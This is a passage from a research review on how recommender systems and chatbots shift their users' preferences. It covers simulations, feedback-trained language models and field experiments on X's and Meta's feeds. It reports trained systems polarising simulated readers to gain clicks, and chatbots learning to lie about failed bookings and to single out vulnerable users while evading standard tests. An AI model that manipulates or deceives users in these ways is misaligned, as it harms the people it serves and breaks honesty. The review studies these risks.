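A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a learner starts to change its users to improve its score. They call an incentive present if the change would improve the score, and hidden if the learner would still not act on it after unlimited training. Designers who make a recommender short-sighted are relying on the incentive staying hidden. Changing users would still improve the recommender's score, but training is not supposed to teach it to do so.

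Krueger and colleagues built two simple numerical tests of this situation. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and its error is the squared distance from the truth. The best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts slightly more than 0.5 for one number, the other is certain to be zero at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the next error. If both variances start at 1, a learner that does this every time has an average error of about 1.25 instead of 2. The equivalent in a recommender would be making a worse recommendation now that makes the user easier to predict later.

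The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is responding to a longer-term incentive that they meant to hide from it.

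Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning machine learning systems that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rule for scoring performance stayed the same, but with large populations and frequent selection the learners often failed. Each learner still optimised only for the current step, but selection favoured learners that had made the sacrifice earlier and were now benefiting from it.

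A learner can also fail without any selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning 30 times on the dilemma, again counting only the current reward, and in 10 runs the agent cooperated most of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore stay almost equal, even though defecting is always better at the current step. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect. Still, a designer who sets the horizon to one step cannot assume that the system will act as if only the current reward mattered.

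Their remedy, "context swapping", rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice moves on before it can benefit, and the next learner to arrive benefits instead. This reduced the failures to near the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

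### Recommenders that move simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Whenever it puts an article at the top of a reader's page, readers of that type become slightly more interested in that type of article. They also become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the article interested them.

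The researchers built this simulation so that any recommender changes its readers, then tested whether population-based training would make the change larger. Over 20 trials, each with 20 networks, this training made predictions accurate sooner and moved readers' interests faster and further from where they began. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also caused more change than equally accurate networks trained without it. Less accurate networks caused less change. Context swapping did not help, probably because the copies of the readership grew different from one another and each network kept being given readers it had not learned to predict.

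The readership typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. A type's interests change only when one of its members visits, so readers who stay away keep their tastes, but the recommender gets no clicks from which to infer those tastes. It could learn about these readers again only if they came back.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment uses a recommender that plans ahead, and they define "user tampering" in causal terms. User tampering is learnable if recommendations can affect a user's hidden interests and some such effect would raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, in a world where recommendations never changed anyone. Because the definition of exploitation concerns the system's strategy, a recommender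 can change its users a great deal by accident without exploiting user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why remedies for reward tampering, such as Everitt and colleagues' direct learning, do not apply to recommender systems. Those remedies assume that the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with does not affect what happens next in the world, but a reader's interests do, because they determine the clicks. A system that ignored everything that depends on the reader's interests could not learn to recommend.

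Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a site that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is represented by three probabilities of clicking, one per source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing articles, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the others. Showing a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side multiplies their click probability for their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability can't exceed 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan, though they call the rule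 greatly simplified.

Under this rule, a system can get more clicks in total by accepting fewer at first. If each right-wing article multiplied the strong-left user's interest in left-wing ones by 1.1, showing this user only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the probability of a click on a left-wing article to its maximum and bring about 18 clicks.

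Q-learning found this kind of strategy. For left-wing users, the trained recommender tested reactions to centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter, although the users rarely clicked on them, and mostly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Without the polarising effect, showing right-wing articles to a user already identified as left-wing would have served no purpose. The recommender showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, mainly the kind of articles they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training, and retraining produced much the same strategy each time.

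For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a simple policy that recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar number of clicks, which they take as a sign that training leads to tampering even when a safer policy would do about as well. However, about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarises its users before it picks a source. The result shows that a recommender can get these clicks without planning to change its users, but not that it could get them without changing them.

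The reward in this experiment counted only clicks, whereas Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed rewards to encourage shifts in simulated users' political beliefs. One agent was rewarded for polarising users and another for depolarising them. An experiment like Sparr's can show whether someone could build a manipulative recommender on purpose, but not whether a recommender would become manipulative when rewarded only for clicks.

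### Estimating a shift before deployment

A real platform can't directly observe the rule by which its users' preferences change. It only has records of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to learn the rule from such records, so that a platform could predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it.

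In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the item and that taste. Users choose from a feed at random but are more likely to pick items they value more. They expect future feeds to resemble the latest one, and they tend to adopt tastes that would make those feeds more enjoyable while still giving weight to what they like now. Their tastes are initially clustered around 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 270 degrees, and a similar but weaker effect occurs near 80 degrees. Consistent users are easier to satisfy, so the researchers deliberately created an incentive for a recommender to move people towards these two regions.

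One experiment compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole session. The reinforcement-learning policy moved simulated users' tastes far from where they started and made them similar to one another. The short-sighted policy had the same effect, but it was much weaker.

To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline for how users' tastes would have developed anyway. Ideally, they would have used people who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. They approximated this with a random recommender and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". In the simulation, these shifts moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from those caused by the trained recommenders.

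They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. They also trained "penalised" policies to maximise the sum of the three scores.

| Policy | By current preferences | By original preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
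| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.)

The unpenalised reinforcement-learning policy scored 35% below the short-sighted policy in total, and the short-sighted policy scored 40% below the penalised reinforcement-learning policy. But the unpenalised policy scored highest by users' current preferences, which are all that ordinary engagement figures would measure. By users' original preferences, the items they chose under that policy had a value of about zero, no better than items unrelated to their taste.

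The penalised policies had an advantage in this comparison because they were optimised for the same total used to rank them, so the individual columns are more informative. For reinforcement learning, the penalty lowered engagement by 2.21 points, or about 30%, and raised the score under original preferences by 6.29 points. The short-sighted policy did better on every measure, including engagement, with the penalty than without it.

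These results used the simulation's true rule for how tastes change. To do without it, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of feeds and choices. They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each, using recommenders that chose feeds largely at random, and kept a quarter of the records for testing. Given a user's history, the network outputs probabilities for the user's next taste, which an assumed model of choice converts into probabilities for the user's next pick. Training adjusts the network to raise the probabilities of the items users actually picked. Because the records don't include tastes, the network has to learn how tastes change from their effects on choices.

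To predict the effect of a new recommender, the network estimates a user's present taste, the recommender produces a feed, and the network simulates a choice from it. That choice is added to the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast for the whole population. The network reproduced the drift under a purely random recommender fairly closely, although the records came from somewhat different recommenders.

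A reinforcement-learning policy can also train on these simulated users. A penalised policy trained this way scored 15.52 with the true users, close to the 16.05 it reached when trained on them directly. The network's estimate for the unpenalised policy trained the same way was less accurate, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A platform relying on the network would have ranked the two policies correctly but underestimated how far the worse one moved people from their original tastes.

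The method depends heavily on the assumed model of choice, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model that was wrong about how consistently people with different tastes choose. The network's estimates of preferences stayed close to those of a benchmark that used the exact rules by which tastes change, though they got worse when the researchers made the error larger. A wrong model also predicted choices less accurately in the records kept for testing. A platform can use this to look for a wrong model, because it can check its predictions of choices even though it can never check its estimates of preferences.

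This is a fairly gentle test, because the wrong model still had the right general form and still assumed that people favour what they like. Carroll and colleagues point out that different estimates of preferences can imply the same choices, in which case the choices cannot be used to tell which estimate is correct. They did not find this to be a problem in their simulation, where the form of the network's estimates steered it towards sensible answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners implies that, with real people, a platform could predict choices perfectly and still be wrong about preferences.

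*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests a learned simulator of this kind by changing five-star ratings in a user's history to one star and checking that the simulated reactions change to match. It also lets several policies recommend items over ten turns and compares their cumulative rewards. A higher cumulative reward could come from serving a user's taste better or from changing it, and distinguishing the two would require a comparison with the user's starting preferences.

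### Approval without a changed user

Chatbots can win approval in ways other than recommending things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that had already had safety training. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the cycle with the updated version.

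About 130,000 opening situations covered four kinds of conversation: emotional support, bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot's behaviour before training was almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users in harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agree with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

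At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the emotional-support conversations reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information it received and to behave harmfully mainly with them. It could do this even when the cue was unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, the vulnerable users differed only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster.

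In another variant, the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users were vulnerable, and Williams and colleagues expect the figures to depend on that share. When the chatbot is unsure about a user, the expected reward for harmful behaviour rises with the share of users who are vulnerable.

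Safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failures and learned to talk people out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly did not detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same on them after training as before.

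Most of this approval came without any change in what users wanted. The user who gives a thumbs up after a false booking confirmation still wants the ticket, and would withdraw the approval if they learned that the booking had failed. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's preferences or values, although they note that the mathematics of changing reward functions could describe both.

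By contrast, a user whom the chatbot had persuaded not to want the ticket might still approve after learning everything that had happened. The thumbs up is the same in both cases, so training on it rewards both equally.

Two kinds of conversation come closer to changing the user. When the chatbot talks someone out of a booking, it tries to change what they want within the conversation, though their opening message still records the original wish. In the conversations about risky choices, a simulated user who takes the risk has a good experience and then rates the chatbot more highly, and the chatbot learned to make this outcome more likely. It changes the user's situation, and the researchers decided in advance that the new situation would improve the ratings. The simulated users carry nothing into a later conversation in either case, so these experiments cannot show a lasting change of preference.

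*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses simulated users who offer even less to exploit. It continually updates a model on feedback from a second language model, which stays fixed. In one setting, the simulated users say only positive things and accept refusals without objection. If the updated model becomes misaligned in this setting, the cause can't be a change in the users or a reward for harmful answers.

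*PRISM-X* (2026) compares real conversations with ones in which a language model plays the user. It finds that people are less sycophantic than the chatbots they talk to, while simulated users are more so. Simulated users become highly sycophantic in their first response to the chatbot and grow more so as the conversation continues, whereas people's sycophancy rises only gradually. How much the user and chatbot influence each other, and in which direction, also differs between real and simulated conversations. A chatbot trained on simulated approval may therefore learn from users who are easier to please than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give exploitable feedback. This answers the objection about how common such users are, but it is still unclear how strongly they would react and for how long.

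### Recovering the starting preferences

Krueger and colleagues measured how far readers' interests moved but did not try to work out the original interests from later behaviour. Neither did Kasirzadeh and Evans or Williams and colleagues. Only Carroll and colleagues ran such a test, which they report in an appendix.

Carroll and colleagues were concerned that earlier recommenders have already influenced a platform's existing users. To find out what a different recommender would have done from the beginning, the platform first has to estimate each user's initial preferences. They therefore trained another network to infer these preferences from a record of ten feeds and choices. It did almost as well as an exact calculation with full knowledge of how tastes change. A wrong model of choice reduced accuracy less here than in predictions of future preferences. The network was less accurate at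 estimating how the same users' preferences would have developed under the random recommender.

This result is encouraging about using records to estimate users' original tastes, but it is weak evidence about conversion. The estimate uses the whole record, including the user's first choice, which reflected their original taste. All the users also started with similar tastes, so even a guess made without a record would have been fairly good. The records came from largely random recommenders, not from the reinforcement-learning policy that gathered everyone in one region.

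The comparison with exact calculation also has a limit. If a recommender had made all users identical and the record began only afterwards, exact calculation would fail too, and a network that failed equally badly would appear to match it. A test for permanent loss would need to train a recommender that changes users' preferences, discard the record from before and during the change, and then let a new system choose the most revealing feeds. The share of original preferences it recovered would show how much evidence was left.

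The published rules of the other simulations are enough for a rough answer without running them again. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, each article shown adds 0.003 to one of a reader type's interests and then rescales them all. Someone with the log of articles and an exact measurement of current interests could undo these steps one at a time, because only one earlier state could have led to each result. In practice, the evidence fades. Once a type is interested almost entirely in one kind of article, showing it another thousand of that kind makes what remains of its other interests about 20 times smaller. Because clicks are random, the recommender would need far more of them to detect those interests.

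In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarisation changes only a user's interest in their own side. The strong-left and moderate-left users can both end up clicking on 75% of left-wing articles, but the strong-left user still clicks on a centrist article with probability 0.1 and the moderate-left user with probability 0.25. Showing centrist articles doesn't change anyone's interests, so a recommender could use them to tell the two users apart without influencing either. Thirty centrist articles, a full session's worth, would identify the user correctly about 86% of the time if both were equally likely. The trained recommender shows mostly left-wing articles by then, so it collects little of this evidence.

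Two users who differed only in their initial interest in left-wing articles would become identical once that interest reached the ceiling for both. No later recommendation could make them differ again, because nothing in the simulation lowers an interest once it has risen. The evidence of their initial difference is permanently lost, but this is not an epistemic trap, because left-wing articles suit both users best.

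The recommender makes matters slightly worse by keeping a running count of articles shown and clicked for each source without recording their order. It therefore cannot distinguish a steady interest from one that rose during the session. A log with dates would help.

This recommender also spends its opening phase identifying which side the user is on, because that determines which articles will polarise them. It therefore gathers some evidence about the original preference before changing it. A system that benefits from moving all users to the same preference, like the reinforcement-learning policy in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, has less need for evidence of where each user started.

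A penalty for unnatural preference shifts would not necessarily protect the evidence either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random feeds also change users' preferences, and a policy that reproduced those changes exactly would incur no penalty for them, no matter how similar the users became. The separate term for original preferences rewards the system for continuing to serve them, but the system can do so only as well as it can estimate those preferences from the record.

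All these answers about recovery depend on rules the experimenters wrote. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users can become more partisan but never less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) assumes that people have an innate opinion that keeps influencing them. As in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, one kind of user settles at a fixed mixture of the recommended opinion and the innate one, so the innate opinion can still be recovered. Another kind gradually stops clicking and returns to the innate opinion. With users like these, waiting or asking them to take a break would recover evidence that no strategy could recover from a user at Kasirzadeh and Evans's ceiling.

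Carroll and colleagues use records to learn the rule for how users change, which is an improvement on writing it by hand, but the records in their experiment came from simulated users whose rule they had also written. The experiments show that common training methods can find and use a way of changing users that increases the system's reward, when one exists. We need data from real people to learn whether they change in such ways, and whether they change back when the system stops influencing them.

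## Field studies of feeds and chatbots

Studies of real users can address two questions that simulations leave open. The first is whether a change of preference reverses when the influence stops. If it does, the earlier preference becomes observable again, as Bob's did. If it doesn't, researchers usually detect the change by comparing the people affected with people the influence didn't reach, who may be few on a popular platform. The second question is whether researchers could still measure the change without that comparison group. An experiment on the social network X is relevant to both questions.

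### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had already been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

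The study amounts to two experiments. The researchers could compare people who stayed on the chronological feed with those who switched from it to the algorithm, and people who stayed on the algorithm with those who left it.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, moved to algorithm | Started on algorithm, stayed | Started on algorithm, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
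| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval that excludes any move back of more than about 0.03, so users who switched the algorithm off moved back less than a third as far as those who switched it on had moved.

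People's party identification and feelings towards the two parties did not change in either experiment. The shift in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### The accounts people kept following

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would show them. The algorithm made posts by political activists 27% more likely to appear and posts by news organisations 58% less likely. It favoured conservative posts by 20% and liberal ones by 3%.

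People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one started to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues checked what that feed would have contained for each person at the end of the study. It would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Switching in the other direction made no significant difference, because people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it.

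Switching off the algorithm therefore removes the ranking but leaves much of what it led people to choose. Similarly, if the music assistant stopped suggesting A after the user had filled a library with A, the library would still be full of A.

### An experiment that could only switch the algorithm off

In an earlier and much larger study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election. A control group kept the algorithmic feed. The users who switched spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed a good deal. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil posts fell by 43%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020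 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. But political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on political views. However, everyone in the experiment had already been using the algorithm. Suppose that their earlier exposure had moved their attitudes by an amount E, and that a share k of this change remains after the algorithm is gone. The control group still has the whole of E and the chronological group has kE, so the experiment measures the difference,

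(1 − k)E.

This is zero if the algorithm had no effect (E = 0) or if it had a large effect that lasted (k = 1). A bigger sample would not help, since both cases give the same result. To tell the cases apart, researchers need people whom the algorithm has not yet influenced, because switching it on for them measures E itself.

X still had such people, or at least similar ones. The finding depends entirely on the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed, about 1,200 participants. If Gauthier and colleagues had recruited only people on the default feed, they would have found no effect, as in the Meta study.

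Even these users had some exposure to the algorithm. X had introduced it in 2016, so some of them may have used it for years before opting out, and they also saw posts by people who still used it. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the Meta researchers gave the same kind of spillover as one explanation for their own result, and that they also thought three months might have been too short.

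Another problem with the Meta experiment is that the control group's feed changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed around the election, some of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and much of that gap may have come from the emergency changes. The platform decides what the "usual" feed is and can change it without telling anyone.

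The group that made the X result possible, people using a chronological feed, may also be shrinking. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reports that X now uses its chatbot, Grok, to rank posts from followed accounts, although users can still ask for chronological order. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, neither of X's feeds is now chronological when a user logs in. A researcher who repeated the experiment would probably find fewer people on a chronological feed, and they would probably be more unusual.

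### Whether the change on X was lasting

Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes the effects as persisting "even after users return to a chronological feed". The experiment did not test this directly, because no participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by combining results from two different groups of people, one whose attitudes changed when the algorithm was turned on and one whose attitudes didn't change when it was turned off.

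That inference is weaker than either result alone, because the researchers randomly assigned who changed feeds, but not who started on which feed. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But people who turn off a default setting may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. For example, they may want more control over what they see and react more strongly when an algorithm takes over. If so, the algorithm might have changed them without having changed the other 76%.

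The algorithm's influence may also have continued after people left it. They still saw posts from accounts they had found through it, which may be the only reason their attitudes stayed the same. Studies in which people deactivate their accounts remove both the algorithm and the content. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, and one from 2020, in which it reduced reported net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold. These results suggest that some views shift back once all the content is gone, but they don't show that people return to the views they held before joining, since nobody had measured those.

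Seven weeks is a short time to look for a reversal. Even if the attitudes and the followed accounts were both stable over that period, people may unfollow accounts or lose interest over a year or two.

A lasting change in people's attitudes would not by itself destroy the evidence of what they thought before. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their party, their feelings towards both parties and their satisfaction with life, so researchers could compare each person's later answers with the earlier ones. But the researchers asked only at the end about the attitudes that did change, which were those on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine.

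For those attitudes, random assignment shows the average change but not who changed. Of every 100 people who switched to the algorithmic feed, about 25 called the investigations into Trump unacceptable. About 20 would have done so anyway, judging by the people who stayed on the chronological feed. If nobody changed in the opposite direction, roughly one in five of those who now hold this opinion acquired it during the experiment, but the final survey doesn't show which ones. An observer who knows how many people were converted to A, but not which people, is in the same position. This is well short of an epistemic trap, because people's old posts may show what they thought in June 2023, and some people may remember.

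### When a chatbot learns from people it has influenced

A feed algorithm learns from one person's behaviour and then acts mainly on that person. Chatbot developers train a model on many people's words and ratings, and the model then talks to all of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop can entrench a population's beliefs and reduce their variety until the alternatives disappear.

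In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a noisy measurement, combines all their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and reports the result. The AI combines everyone's reports into its next estimate. It gives each person's report a weight λ1, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight λ2, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The AI's estimate already contains each person's earlier reports, but people treat it as independent evidence, so they count the same measurements twice, report the result, and later count them again.

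Confidence here is precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. A unit of precision reported by one person adds λ1 to the AI's precision, and the AI's next estimate passes λ1λ2 back to each of the N − 1 people. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the echoed precision by

(N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this number is below 1, the echoes die away and new measurements outweigh them. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few measurements determine the answer. At 1.1, 50 trips multiply an early report's contribution by about 117. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 if the number is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is higher. (The printed theorem refers to each person's average of their own measurements, which always approaches the truth. The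 result applies to the combined estimates that people report.) With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust large groups less, so a larger population does not guarantee lock-in.

The original evidence survives in this model, though only in private. Anyone who knew λ2 and had a log of the AI's estimates could subtract the AI's contribution from a person's report and recover what the person measured. But as the echoes grow, the person's own measurements make up less and less of the report, and eventually a tiny error in λ2 would swamp them.

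The model is about facts, which limits how far it applies to preferences. Everyone in it is measuring the same number, so agreement on the right answer would be a success. People's tastes and values differ to begin with, so a version for preferences would have to give each person a different number to find. Agreement of any kind would then mean that most people had lost track of their own number.

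Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They assigned opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum to 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their opinions, and then revised their own views. On all four topics, the group converged, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme position to the other. On whether the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have stepped down earlier, opinions started in two opposed camps and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds, so nobody could have told from the final opinions alone which camp a given copy came from.

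But the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. *PRISM-X* also found that simulated users tend to be more agreeable than people. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but not how strong it is among humans.

### Signs of the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues used WildChat to study real users. It is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random were usually on distant branches. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

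If chatbots narrow people's ideas, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time. On value-laden concepts, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the two models, but say this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

The researchers also looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences on users mostly change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would point to the new version. In the main analysis, diversity turned downwards at all three switches, though one of these results depended on how the researchers measured diversity. They then followed the most active 1% of users individually, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six measures pointed towards less diversity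 after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

Even a clear bend would be hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues suppose that each new version narrowed users' ideas because it had learned from more recent human data. But a new version may also write differently or be better at certain tasks, and people may use it for different things. Someone who starts using a chatbot mostly for work will mention fewer moral and political ideas, even if their own ideas have not changed. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised trials.

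Researchers cannot use the WildChat data to answer either question that the X experiment addressed. Everyone in the data was using a chatbot, so there are no non-users for comparison, and nobody asked the users what they thought before they started or after they stopped.

### How much of a conversation's effect remains

Randomised trials of single conversations do have a comparison group, and several have measured people's attitudes again later. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, five to ten months later, the researchers contacted participants again,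 and 2,782 re-rated the positions they had discussed.

Among these people, the AI had originally raised agreement by 12.9 points relative to the control group, and 1.9 points remained at the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Another experiment tested attempts to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence at the time, but when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any difference. The researchers had registered their plans for the original experiments in advance, but not their plan for the follow-up.

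Other trials have used shorter delays. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) contacted people a month after GPT-4o had tried to change their minds on political issues. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or discussed cats and dogs. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after a conversation meant to make them more aware that they could be wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also followed about 50 people for two weeks after a chatbot had tried to shift their moral judgements.

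| Trial | What the conversation changed | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | About a third |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All, or slightly more |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Views on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
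| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Views on policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a single curve. The moral-judgement result is also fragile because it comes from few people and was only just significant at two weeks. In each of the larger trials of political attitudes, most of the effect faded. So after a single conversation, waiting recovers much of the evidence about what people thought beforehand.

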